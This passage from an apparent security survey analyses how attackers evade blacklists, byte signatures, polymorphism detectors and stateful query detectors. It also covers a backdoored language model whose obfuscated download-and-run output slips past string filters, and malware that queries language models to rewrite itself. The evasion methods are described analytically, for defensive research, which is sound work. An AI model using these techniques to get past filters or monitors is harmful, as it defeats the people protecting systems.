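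For reverse engineering, comparing 2,000 new attacks with 2,000 blacklist entries gives 4 million pairs, and on eight datasets none matched. The average $q$ is therefore probably less than one in a million. If it were one in a million, the defender would need roughly 700,000 entries for an even chance of stopping a new attack.

### Why the attacks are so far apart

The number of features explains most of this. The average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6. With $d$ features the squared differences add up to $d/6$ on average, so two random points in the cube are typically

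$$\sqrt{d/6}\approx 0.41\sqrt d$$

apart, about four times the matching radius. The approximation slightly overstates the true mean, but not by much. The exact value for six dimensions in MathWorld's *Hypercube Line Picking* is 0.97, where the formula gives 1.00. A simulation of 10 million pairs in MathWorks' *How Far Apart Are Two Random Points in a Hypercube?* (2017) found a mean of 1.27 in ten dimensions, where the formula gives 1.29.

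Close pairs also become extremely rare as features are added, because the typical distance grows while the standard deviation stays near 0.24. With 60 features, the typical distance is 3.2 and the matching radius is 0.77, so a match would have to be about ten standard deviations below the mean.

A rough check against the experiment is to assume the attacks were uniformly random. The chance that an attack lands within the radius of a given point is then at most the volume of a ball of that radius. With 8 features this volume is about 0.00017, so a blacklist of 2,000 entries would stop at most 28% of new attacks. It would stop at most 5% with 10 features and at most 0.02% with 16. Diabetes has 8 features, Cancer has 10, and every other dataset has at least 16, so the blacklist probably stopped attacks only on Diabetes and Cancer. The uniform assumption is fairly close, since the reverse-engineering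 attacks had a standard deviation of about 0.26 per feature, compared with 0.29 for uniform points.

The same pattern appears in the average distance from each attack to its five nearest neighbours in the same batch:

| Dataset | Features | Matching radius | Neighbour distance, anchor points | Neighbour distance, reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Cancer | 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
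| Digits08 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| CAPTCHA | 26 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 2.04 |
| Sonar | 60 | 0.77 | 1.37 | 2.22 |

The anchor-point attacks are closer together, but on most datasets their average distance to five neighbours is above the blacklist's radius. A blacklist can still stop many of them, because one entry within the radius is enough to block an attack.

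Much of the difference between the two methods may also come from the noise level rather than from how the attacker explored. The anchor-points attack used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every feature, which moves a point by about $0.1\sqrt d$, the same as the matching radius. The reverse-engineering attack used noise of 0.5, which moves a point five times as far. Sethi and Kantardzic tried the anchor-points attack with more noise on Credit, Theorem and Spambase. The attacks became more varied, but their success rate dropped quickly, and Sethi and Kantardzic concluded that reverse engineering was the better way to gain variety. The surrogate seems to let the attacker take large steps without wasting many attacks. The 45% figure could also change a lot with a slightly wider or narrower radius, because the radius is so close to the size of the anchor-points attack's noise.

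### Why a wider radius blocks legitimate inputs

A defender could try to catch the varied attacks by widening the radius. The number of false positives this adds depends on where the legitimate inputs are.

Suppose there are 16 features, the blacklist holds 2,000 uniformly random attacks, and legitimate inputs have values near 0.75 on every feature. At the study's radius of 0.40, the blacklist stops practically no new random attacks. By my rough calculation, it stops about half of them at a radius of 0.8 and nearly all at 1.0. But at 0.8 it would also block almost nine in ten legitimate inputs, because they are closer to the middle of the cube than most random points and so tend to be closer to the blacklist entries.

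If legitimate inputs instead sit in a corner of the cube, as most real emails do on Spambase's features, random attacks are further from them, so a wide blacklist radius blocks fewer legitimate inputs. But then the defender hardly needs a blacklist, and could block anything far from known legitimate inputs.

Lengthening the blacklist also adds false positives, because the coverage formula applies to legitimate inputs too. If a legitimate input has a one in ten million chance of matching any given entry, a blacklist of 2,000 entries blocks it 0.02% of the time, and one of 700,000 entries blocks it about 7% of the time. Sethi and Kantardzic say they chose their radius to balance blocked attacks against false positives, but they give no false-positive rate, so it's hard to judge whether a real service could have used a wider radius.

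### What counts as a successful attack

Sethi and Kantardzic's success rates use a generous definition, which counts an attack as effective if the classifier labels it legitimate. Neither method checks whether the input, which in this study is only a list of numbers, still does anything harmful.

Some of these lists probably correspond to no possible input. The experiments encode categories as yes/no features with values of 0 or 1, but adding noise and mixing two points produces values in between, and the published algorithms don't round them. A Spambase point with middling values on most features would describe an email unlike almost any that people send. An attacker who had to build a real message or connection for each point would have far fewer points to choose from, and the usable ones could be much closer together.

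The classifiers also accepted a large share of possible inputs. On Cancer and Qsar, about 99% of the anchor-point probes succeeded. Finding seeds on Qsar took about 50 random tries, which fits a classifier that accepts roughly 98% of the cube, since most of the tries would be needed to find a single rejected point. If so, an attacker who submitted random numbers would have succeeded about 98% of the time, so success rates of 99% and 100% are weak evidence that the attacks are effective.

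This also affects how to interpret the surrogate's results. The surrogate classified only 42% of the original data correctly on Qsar, and only 48% in the Google test on Spambase, yet nearly all of the resulting attacks got through. The paper presents this as evidence that partial reverse engineering is enough, but it may equally mean that almost any point would have got through on these datasets, even without a surrogate. Datasets where the classifier rejected many probes, such as Diabetes and Digits08, are better evidence that the attack methods make a difference, and both methods still succeeded at least 93% of the time on them.

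The blacklist test favoured the defender in two ways. The defender caught all of the first 2,000 attacks, which would take a long time if each use had only a 10% chance of discovery, and the attacker didn't know about the blacklist. An adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, could discard any candidate too close to an input already used, so the 45% figure is probably optimistic. But the defender used the 2,000 confirmed attacks only to compare distances. Training a new classifier on them might well have let it separate random-looking points from real inputs. The defender also never examined the probes, as a stateful detector would.

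The geometric argument still holds despite these objections. A blacklist that compares whole inputs will fail against attacks that can vary freely in many features, whatever the payload. This experiment doesn't show how many features a real attacker can vary freely.

### Tighter filters and what they reveal

If most of the cube is open to attackers, a defender can accept less of it. A one-class classifier does this by learning the region that legitimate inputs occupy and rejecting everything else. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) tested such a classifier against the anchor-points attack. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 4% on artificial data with ten features, but only from 99% to 88% on CAPTCHA.

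They argue that this protection makes the attacks that do succeed harder to detect. Suppose an input has ten yes/no features, and the one legitimate example has "yes" for all of them. A filter that requires all ten accepts only one of the 1,024 possible inputs, so a random guess will almost certainly fail. But an attacker who does get in has copied the legitimate example exactly, and no retrained classifier can separate the two. A filter that checks a single feature accepts half of all guesses, but the attacker learns nothing about the other nine. Most successful attacks will then differ from the legitimate example, and the defender can use those differences to retrain the classifier.

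On CAPTCHA, the share of attacks that landed among the legitimate training data rose from 1% with an ordinary classifier to 23% with the one-class classifier. Security researchers call such attacks data nullification because they make the defender's existing training data useless. The defender then has to find new features and collect new examples.

Making the classifier accept or reject uncertain inputs partly by chance reduced the attack success rate by about 23% on average. An attacker who submitted each probe five times, and trusted only those accepted every time, recovered most of the loss. This takes five times as many probes, so the randomness would still help a defender who limits or charges for queries.

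Sethi and colleagues proposed leaving half of the features out of the deployed classifier. An attacker can't learn from probing that these features matter, because they don't affect the classifier's answers. The attacks still beat the deployed classifier about 99% of the time. But a second classifier, trained only on the hidden features, accepted 32% of the attacks on the two handwriting datasets, 47% on a set of phishing pages, and 65% to 67% on CAPTCHA and the artificial data. Leaving out half of the features lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than five percentage points.

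### Predict-Detect

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, turned this idea into a working system called Predict-Detect. It uses two classifiers trained on separate sets of features. The prediction model accepts or rejects each input, so attackers can probe it. The detection model classifies the same inputs, but its output never affects the system's answers. On ordinary traffic the two mostly agree. Attackers who have learned what the prediction model accepts will often submit inputs that the detection model rejects, so a rise in disagreement suggests an attack.

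Both models need enough informative features to work well. The system ranks the features by how well each one separates the two classes and assigns them alternately to the two models, so that neither gets all the good ones. Security data often contain a lot of redundant information, which makes this easier. On a spam dataset with 499 features, a single classifier was 96.2% accurate, and the weaker of two classifiers trained on half the features each was 95.9% accurate. The drop was larger on phishing pages, from 96.3% to 92.1%.

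The system keeps a running average of the disagreement. For each new input $x_t$,

$$P_t=\frac{N-1}{N}\,P_{t-1}+\frac{1}{N}\,D_t,$$

where $D_t$ is 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree, and $N$ (500 in the first tests) determines how quickly older inputs lose weight. The defender measures the normal level of disagreement and its standard deviation on the training data. If $P_t$ moves more than three standard deviations from normal, the system collects the next $N$ inputs and asks a person to label them. It retrains both models only if the labels show that accuracy has fallen. People therefore label nothing until there is some reason for suspicion.

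To test this, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated streams of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious, with the attack starting halfway through. They used four datasets and a stronger version of the anchor-points attack, in which the attacker discards anchor points that satisfy only some of the features that seem to matter. This makes the attacks look more like legitimate inputs.

A classifier that never changed averaged between 69% and 74% accuracy over the stream. One that received the correct label for every input, and retrained when its accuracy dropped, reached 94% to 98%. When Predict-Detect redistributed the features at each retraining, it reached 91% to 97% with labels for only 2.5% of the inputs. An earlier detector by the same authors, which watches for inputs near the classifier's boundary, never raised an alarm because the attacker had learned to avoid that region.

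They then ran five attacks in a row, with the attacker probing the updated classifier each time. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 55% for the classifier that was never updated, while Predict-Detect stayed between 91% and 97% with labels for 5% of the inputs. Predict-Detect raised five alarms on each dataset.

Because half of all traffic is a high share for attacks, they also tested smaller shares on the artificial data, with a more sensitive alarm. When attacks made up 5% of all traffic, a person who labelled 25 randomly chosen inputs after an alarm would find about one attack. Choosing up to half of the 25 from inputs on which the models disagreed raised the share of attacks among the labelled inputs to 48%. The F-measure, which combines how many attacks a classifier catches with how often the inputs it flags are attacks, was 0.84 with this method and 0.66 with random labelling.

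Variety doesn't help an attacker against Predict-Detect the way it does against a blacklist, because the system never compares one attack with another. Random variation in the hidden features may even hurt the attacker, since it makes the detection model more likely to disagree. But the alarm applies to the stream as a whole, so the system goes on accepting attacks while the disagreement builds up and a person labels the sample. It therefore suits a defender who can tolerate some losses better than one who must stop every attack.

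The simulated attacker also had no legitimate examples beyond the seed and didn't know that any features were hidden. A spammer with a mailbox full of genuine messages could copy their values on every feature, including those that probing suggests are irrelevant, and both models might then accept the result. Splitting the features again after each attack is also risky, because features hidden in one round may be open to probing in the next. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that a patient attacker could combine what each round reveals, and they advise keeping the original split as long as it gives accurate models. In the five-attack test, keeping the split lowered accuracy by up to three percentage points and led to one or two false alarms on three of the four datasets.

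## Byte signatures against code that changes its form

An approximate blacklist compares whole inputs, while a signature matches only a part that every variant contains. Attackers respond by removing the constant parts, and some defenders now examine what the code does, or the software flaw it exploits, instead of its bytes.

### How a signature is made

An analyst or a program collects several copies of an attack, looks for byte sequences that all of them contain, and discards any that also occur in harmless files or traffic, because those would cause false positives. The signature can be one of the remaining sequences, or a regular expression that requires several short pieces.

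*Network-level polymorphic shellcode detection using emulation* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2007) points out two weaknesses of systems that generate signatures automatically. They need several copies of an attack to produce a signature, so they don't help against an attack aimed at a single target. Some also depend on a first classifier that separates suspicious from harmless traffic, and an attacker can try to mislead that classifier.

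The string also has to be long enough that it rarely appears by chance. In random data, a particular string of $k$ bytes starts at any given position with probability $256^{-k}$. A gigabit connection carries 125 million bytes per second, so a 4-byte string would appear about every 34 seconds and a 9-byte string about once in 1.2 million years. Real data is far from random and contains many common long strings, so antivirus companies tend to use longer signatures. *Similarity-based matching meets Malware Diversity* (Payer, Crane and colleagues, 2014) cites a count of more than 83,000 signatures averaging over 25 bytes, of which only 43 were shorter than 10 bytes.

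### Code that decrypts itself

Much of the research on polymorphism concerns shellcode, the machine code that an attacker injects into a running program through a software flaw. A polymorphic engine produces many versions of the same shellcode by encrypting the main body with a new random key each time, so the body has no constant bytes for a signature to match. A 32-bit key alone gives about 4.3 billion versions.

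The computer can't run encrypted code, so the engine adds a short decoder that restores the body. The decoder has to run first, so it can't be encrypted. It is typically 30 to 50 bytes long, in shellcode of several hundred to several thousand bytes. A simple engine uses the same decoder every time, so the decoder's bytes make a good signature. Better engines also vary the decoder by reordering its steps, replacing instructions with equivalent ones and inserting instructions that have no effect.

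Attackers can vary the other parts more easily. Shellcode often begins with a run of instructions that do nothing, so that the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where execution will start. One engine's developer found 55 single-byte instructions that serve this purpose, which gives about $2.5\times10^{17}$ versions of a ten-byte run. Many attacks on Windows don't need the run.

### Six engines compared

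The decoder is the hardest part to disguise, so Song, Locasto and colleagues (2010), in *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, measured how much it varies. They encoded one piece of shellcode 10,000 times with each of six engines. ADMmutate and CLET were separate tools, and the other four engines came from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security.

They treated a decoder of $d$ bytes as a point with $d$ coordinates, each between 0 and 255. Their first measure, variation strength, describes how widely the points spread. It uses the covariance matrix of the $N$ decoders $x_1,\dots,x_N$ around their mean $\mu$:

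$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{T},\qquad \Psi=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\lambda_i}.$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma$ are the variances along the main directions of the cloud of points, so $\Psi$ is an average standard deviation. Uniformly random bytes have a standard deviation of about 73.9, and the random strings in the experiment had a $\Psi$ of 73.74.

This measure overrates an engine that only shifts the same code along by a few bytes. Every byte position then holds a different value, although the code is unchanged. Song and colleagues therefore added a distance that tries every rotation of one decoder against the other and keeps the smallest result:

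$$\delta(x,y)=\min_{r}\frac{\lVert x-\text{rot}(y,r)\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert+\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Propagation strength is the average of this distance over all pairs, with a penalty for constant bytes:

$$\Phi=\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{d}\Big)\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\delta(x_i,x_j),$$

where $\eta$ is the number of bytes that stay the same in all the decoders. Song and colleagues treat this value as a guide to how long an engine's shellcode can spread before a defender has enough samples to train a detector. The overall strength is $\Psi\Phi$, and the final score divides it by the strength of random strings.

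| Engine | Propagation strength | Variation strength | Score relative to random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call4dWord | 0.12 | 14.62 | 0.08 |
| Fnstenv Mov | 0.14 | 15.70 | 0.10 |
| Jumpcall Additive | 0.22 | 44.62 | 0.46 |
| Shikata Ga Nai | 0.27 | 53.24 | 0.67 |
| CLET | 0.28 | 53.00 | 0.69 |
| ADMmutate | 0.30 | 68.76 | 0.96 |
| Random bytes, 0 to 127 | 0.29 | 36.90 | 0.50 |
| Random bytes, 0 to 255 | 0.29 | 73.74 | 1.00 |

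The first version of the study (Song et al., 2007) has somewhat lower scores, from 0.07 to 0.91, but ranks the engines in the same order.

### A high score and a constant string

CLET had the second-highest score of the six engines, but a single signature could catch all of its decoders because each contained the same nine bytes, which cleared the processor's working registers and set up the loop. Song and colleagues found such repeated bytes by stacking the decoders as rows of a greyscale image, in which a constant byte appears as a vertical stripe.

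The score depends on how much the decoders vary on average, but a signature needs only one stretch that doesn't vary. The penalty for constant bytes is too mild to make up for this. In a 40-byte decoder, nine constant bytes reduce propagation strength by only 22%, even though they give the defender a string that matches every variant. The score makes the opposite error with the random strings limited to values from 0 to 127, which have no constant bytes but score lower than CLET.

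ADMmutate also left a constant four-byte string. Song and colleagues considered it too short to use as a signature, which fits the estimate of a chance match every 34 seconds on a busy connection.

CLET's weakness was also easy to remove. Song and colleagues built an engine that used CLET to encrypt the body and ADMmutate to hide CLET's decoder, and this hid the nine-byte string. A signature based on bytes that an engine leaves unchanged can therefore work well until someone fixes the engine.

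### Why general modelling looked intractable

Song and colleagues argued that defenders probably cannot build one model that covers all decoders, including those from engines nobody has seen yet. The constant bytes differ from engine to engine, so a signature for one engine's decoders does not detect another's. A broader model has to cover more of the space of possible byte strings, which also contains legitimate data. Even a small overlap is a serious problem on a fast network. A gigabit connection carries 125,000 packets of 1,000 bytes per second, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 125 false alerts every second.

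To see how much of the space of possible byte strings decoders could fill, they searched for 10-byte strings that behave like the core of a decoder by repeatedly modifying memory close to themselves. They altered and recombined about 45,000 known examples and ran each result in an emulator. After several weeks, the search had found about two million different strings and showed no sign of slowing down. The strings' byte values were spread almost evenly, and their three-byte sequences were scattered over the whole possible range.

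This is good evidence that a short list of strings can't cover all decoders, but it doesn't show that the decoders fill the space. There are about $1.2\times10^{24}$ ten-byte strings, so two million are a tiny fraction. Some of the variety may also come from bytes that don't affect the loop and could take almost any value. Even widely scattered decoders can look different from legitimate traffic, because random-looking bytes stand out in a web request.

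But an attacker can reduce that contrast with filler. In one simulation, about 200 added bytes brought the shellcode's byte frequencies within the threshold of a detector that compares them with normal traffic. Song and colleagues concluded that defenders should model normal content instead of malicious content. But they also got past Anagram, which does this by storing short byte sequences from normal traffic and raising an alert when too many sequences are unfamiliar. Filler made of familiar pieces worked for sequences of up to five bytes, although the attacker had to split the attack over at least two packets. Modelling normal content therefore has much the same weakness as the one-class classifiers described earlier, which let through the attacks that best resemble legitimate inputs.

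### Programs varied by the compiler

An encrypted body can itself be suspicious, because it looks like random data and few ordinary programs do. Many malware authors use packers, programs that wrap malware in an encrypted or compressed shell. Antivirus products check for signs of packing, such as unusual section names and very few imported functions. They can also unpack files from well-known packers and scan the contents.

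Payer and colleagues avoided this by varying the program while compiling it. A compiler translates source code into machine code and usually has many equivalent ways of doing so. They modified the LLVM compiler to choose among these at random. It reordered instructions, used different registers, moved blocks around and inserted instructions that do nothing. It also encoded the program's stored data with a random key, since a signature could otherwise match the data. The result looks like an ordinary program, but the attacker needs the source code and a compiler that accepts it. Payer and colleagues note that a lot of Windows malware uses features specific to Microsoft's compiler, which their modified LLVM often couldn't handle.

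Payer and colleagues compiled each program ten times and looked for byte sequences longer than ten bytes that several versions shared. Most of these were 10 to 20 bytes long, and very few were longer than 30. The number of shared sequences also fell as more versions were compared. Many were padding between functions, standard start-up code or routine function calls, which harmless programs also contain. Few were plausible signatures, and the researchers expected those to disappear too in a larger set of versions.

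A looser comparison did better for some programs. It represented each version as a set recording how many times each type of instruction occurred, then measured the Jaccard similarity between sets. This is the number of entries that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical sets score 1.

| Program | Similarity between its own versions | Similarity with other programs |
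|---|---|---|
| kbackdoor (small Windows malware) | 0.68 | 0.27 to 0.43 |
| mimikatz (password recovery) | 0.68 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| pwdump (password recovery) | 0.80 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| nmap (network scanner) | 0.71 | 0.27 to 0.43 |
| bzip2 (file compression) | 0.38 | up to 0.34 |
| gobmk (plays the board game Go) | 0.33 | up to 0.34 |

The first four come from a set of five malicious programs and security tools, and any threshold between 0.43 and 0.68 would identify all five. The last two come from a standard processor benchmark suite, where the measure failed on many of the larger programs. Versions of gobmk resembled one another slightly less than they resembled some unrelated programs.

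Part of the reason may be that the measure requires exact counts, so it treats 212 additions in one version and 213 in another as different. A compiler that inserts instructions at random is more likely to change the counts in a long program. But size can't be the whole explanation, because nmap was by far the largest of the five and still easy to identify. The compiler gcc and two other benchmarks scored 1.00 between their own versions. Their instruction counts hadn't changed, so the diversification may not have worked properly on them.

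The gap for small malware may also be narrower in practice. A scanner has to compare each file with a huge number of harmless programs, and some of them will probably resemble the malware more closely than the few in this test did.

### Signatures of the vulnerability

A defender who knows which flaw an attack exploits can ignore the malicious code. Suppose a server crashes, or runs injected code, whenever a certain field in a request is longer than 512 bytes. A filter can block every request in which that field is too long, whatever bytes it contains. Polymorphism doesn't help the attacker evade this filter, because every variant has to trigger the flaw. False positives should also be rare, since the server couldn't have handled such a request safely.

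Song and colleagues describe several systems that use vulnerability signatures, including Shield, from 2004. These signatures describe the conditions under which an input reaches a flaw. They are similar to the detection that Allodi and colleagues thought would force mass attackers to pay for new exploits much sooner. Someone first has to find the flaw and work out exactly which inputs trigger it, and the filter has to parse the request format. Vulnerability signatures don't help when a user voluntarily installs a malicious program.

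Another arrangement, called a shadow honeypot, makes false positives less harmful. A detector sends unusual requests to a closely monitored copy of the server, which processes them and checks whether an attack takes place. If the detector was wrong, the user gets a slower reply instead of a blocked request. The detector can therefore be far more sensitive than one that raises an alert for every request it finds unusual.

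### Running the code

Polychronakis and colleagues use the fact that a polymorphic decoder has to decrypt something. Their detector runs incoming network data as a program in an emulator (software that imitates a processor) and checks whether it behaves like a decoder. This method doesn't depend on the decoder's specific bytes or require earlier samples.

Running the whole attack would require a complete copy of the target's operating system, because the decrypted body opens files and network connections. The decoder only performs calculations on memory that holds the attack itself, so an emulated processor is enough to run it.

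This method wouldn't recognise the programs made by Payer and colleagues, since they aren't shellcode with an encrypted body. For complete programs, antivirus companies use a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch what a program does. Malware often checks for signs of a sandbox and stops if it finds any. Some tools detect this trick, but Payer and colleagues say they are usually too demanding for a consumer's computer.

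### Matching structure

A defender can also compare the structure of programs, without matching exact bytes or running the code. One method is to build a program's control-flow graph, a map of which blocks of instructions can lead to which others. Renaming registers or replacing single instructions leaves this graph unchanged, so different versions of a worm may still have similar graphs.

Self-modifying code can defeat signatures based on a program's control-flow graph, which maps the paths its execution can take. Polychronakis and colleagues changed a decoder so that one of its instructions overwrote another while running. Before it ran, the code appeared to go straight from beginning to end, with no loop and no apparent way to decrypt anything. When an emulator ran it, the overwritten instruction became a jump back to an earlier point, creating a loop. An attacker could use the same trick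 to give every variant a different false graph.

Structure is easier to recover from a short text command. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested filters on the output of a language model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. The model produced a command that downloads and runs a program. Fu and Gao wrote this command in six ways and put each version into the same 144 malicious outputs. A filter that looked for known strings, such as the attacker's domain name, caught every copy of four versions and no copies of the other two. One of the missed versions encoded the whole command, and the other replaced the domain name with a numeric address.

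A structural filter caught all six without a list of known domains and blocked none of the clean responses. It first decoded encoded text and filled in the values of variables, then looked for seven patterns, such as a download that leads directly to execution. The decoding step probably matters as much as the patterns, because it removes the attacker's obfuscation before matching.

The test is small, though. One of the six versions is the unaltered original, so the string filter caught three of five rewritings. The structural rules also explicitly cover forms that occur in the test, including numeric addresses, so a perfect result is less surprising. The 144 copies provide little evidence of how the filter would handle a seventh version, particularly one from an attacker who knows the rules.

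### Malware rewritten by language models

Polymorphic engines usually encrypt the body because rewriting an entire program without changing what it does is hard to automate. Language models that write code make this much easier, at least for short scripts, and the attacker doesn't have to build an engine or modify a compiler.

In June 2025 Google's analysts found PROMPTFLUX, an early attempt at malware that rewrites itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as a script that prompts Google's Gemini model for new code to evade antivirus software. One version prompts the model every hour to rewrite the script's entire source code. The malware was still in development and couldn't yet compromise a victim's computer. In some samples the author had switched off the function that replaces the old code with the new.

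PROMPTFLUX's design also leaves defenders several things to look for. It instructs Gemini to keep the original decoy program, the Gemini access key and the rewriting logic in every new version. Gemini could disguise these parts, but each version still has to contact it over the network. Google, which runs Gemini, can therefore intervene, and it disabled the assets connected with PROMPTFLUX.

APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. This was the first time Google's team had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL uses the model to generate the commands that collect documents and system information, so a scanner won't find those commands in the file. But its requests to the model are fixed text and could serve as a signature themselves.

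Counts of such cases can mislead because they may include research prototypes. The 2025 report also lists PromptLock, ransomware that uses a language model to write its scripts. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, university researchers built it as a proof of concept, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat.

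By May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) listed four malware families that used language models to disguise themselves, but called these efforts "often experimental". Two of them, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, appeared in attacks on Ukrainian organisations by groups with suspected links to Russia. Both contain large amounts of harmless code that a model wrote as camouflage, much as spammers pad messages with innocent words. Some of this camouflage was clumsy. Comments in CANFAIL label certain blocks as unused, and LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. Padding alone doesn't change the malicious code, so a signature for that code would still match unless the attacker also rewrote it.

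The same report describes a criminal group's exploit that Google believes an AI model helped to write. The analysts based this partly on the code's textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and invented severity score. Models, like polymorphic engines, can leave recognisable patterns in the code they produce, but an attacker can ask for a different style or delete the notes.

So far there is little public evidence that rewriting by language models has made scanners miss more malware. Pattern rules were still in routine use in early 2026. In one week that February, Google Threat Intelligence's *New Countries and Industries Profiles, Hacktivist DDoS Activity Dashboard* (2026) announced rules for seven newly tracked malware families and wider detection for 35 existing ones. But like Symantec's attack records, threat-intelligence reports are most likely to miss the best-disguised examples.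 PROMPTFLUX also relied on a small model from 2024, and models have since become much better at programming.

A malicious program whose source code has been rewritten still exploits the same flaw and, in most cases, does the same things to the victim's computer. Rewriting should therefore weaken vulnerability signatures and sandboxes less than it weakens byte signatures. Sandboxes may lose some of this advantage, because malware that gets its commands from a model, as PROMPTSTEAL does, can also vary its actions from one computer to the next.

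## Detecting an attacker's search from similar queries

A stateful detector looks for the similar queries that attackers usually have to send to an image classifier while searching for an attack, whereas blacklists, signatures and sandboxes examine an attack that already exists.

### Why attackers send similar queries

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mislabel one photo after changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker can send images to the classifier but can't see inside it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) divides most such attacks into three steps, which the attacker repeats many times. The attacker estimates which small change would bring the image closer to a wrong label, moves the image slightly in that direction, and locates the boundary between the correct and wrong labels by testing points on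 a line across it.

Estimating which direction to move the image takes many queries, all close to the current image. The NES attack makes several copies of the image with different random noise and compares the classifier's answers. If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker also has to send slightly altered copies of each noisy version and estimate the wanted label's probability from the share that receive it. With default settings, this label-only version sends 50 copies of each of four noisy versions, or 200 queries, before it moves the image once. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen photos.

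To detect an attacker's search, the detector uses a feature extractor to turn each query into a shorter description, such as a list of numbers or hashes. It then measures how far this description is from those in its store of recent queries. If the distance is below a threshold, it rejects the query or bans the account. The store works like an approximate blacklist that contains every recent query, legitimate or malicious. This makes false positives harder to avoid, because one legitimate image can cause another to be blocked.

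### A separate store for each account

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that keeps a separate store of queries for each account. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes. They trained a neural network to reduce the 3,072 numbers in each photo to 256, keeping rotated, shifted or brightened copies of a photo close together and different photos apart.

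For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account and flags an attack if their average distance falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary photos would trigger it if a user sent the whole training set in random order. After a detection, the service bans the account and deletes its stored queries. The attacker then has to open another account, so the number of detections is roughly the number of accounts needed to make one adversarial example.

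NES always succeeded, but it needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack, which moves along the classifier's boundary towards the original photo, needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered one detection for every 51 queries, which is the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The number of accounts the attacker needed therefore depended almost entirely on the length of the search, and an attack that needed a tenth of the queries would need about a tenth of the accounts.

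Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by making the queries more varied. They used query blinding, in which the attacker alters each image before sending it, in a way that should leave its label unchanged. Simple alterations such as changing the brightness lowered NES's success rate to 55% or less and still triggered a detection about every 51 queries. NES did better with a neural network trained to produce very different versions of the same image, succeeding 76% of the time and triggering 97 detections, one for every 138 queries. Comparing raw pixels would have detected this attack only 12 times.

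The attacker can also generate many candidate queries and send only those that are far enough apart. The maximum number that can be selected this way is the packing number from the earlier discussion of blacklists, although here the attacker wants to know it before sending anything. Chen and colleagues found that a simple approximate method selected about twice as many queries as choosing candidates one at a time.

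An attacker with a single account could instead wait for old queries to expire. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, waiting 97 times takes more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending unrelated images. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500.

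### Blacklight's shared store

Banning accounts does little to stop attackers who can open new ones cheaply. Blacklight therefore compares each query with those from all accounts. It rejects matching queries without banning anyone, so a legitimate user whose query is wrongly rejected loses only that answer.

To compare so many images quickly, Blacklight makes a fingerprint of each one:

1. It rounds the pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, into steps of 50. This removes most very small changes.
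2. It lays the values out in a row and moves a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. A CIFAR-10 photo gives 3,053 windows.
3. It computes a hash of each window, mixed with a secret random value.
4. It sorts the hashes numerically and keeps the top 50.

Two images match if their fingerprints share more than 25 hashes. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so similar images share most of their hashes. An attacker who doesn't know the secret value can't predict which windows the fingerprint will include.

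If $D$ of an image's $N$ hashes differ from those of another image, Li and colleagues show that the chance of a match is at most

$$\sum_{k=26}^{50}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}}.$$

The chance that two fingerprints match falls steeply when about half of their hashes differ. If 30% differ, the fingerprints have about 35 hashes in common and almost always match. If 70% differ, they have about 15 in common and almost never match.

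In tests with five attacks on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every search, usually within seven queries, although detecting the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when Blacklight rejected the matching queries. Li and colleagues also tested the per-account detector against an attacker with unlimited accounts. The detector flagged less than 2% of queries, and the attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The share flagged was low because the detector empties its store of queries after each detection.

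Blacklight also empties its store, normally once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and continue the next day, but the fastest attack would then take about three years.

These results depend on the attacker having to stay close to the original photo. With the usual limit on changes, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, Blacklight detected every attack. With a limit of 0.2, it detected only 40% of searches by the Boundary Attack and the same share by HopSkipJump, a faster related attack. Lowering the number of shared hashes required for a match to 15 raised detection to 95% for the Boundary Attack but left it at 40% for HopSkipJump, and 0.74% of ordinary images also matched at that setting. Spammers can change almost everything about a message, so they would probably be even harder to detect this way.

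### Spacing the queries apart

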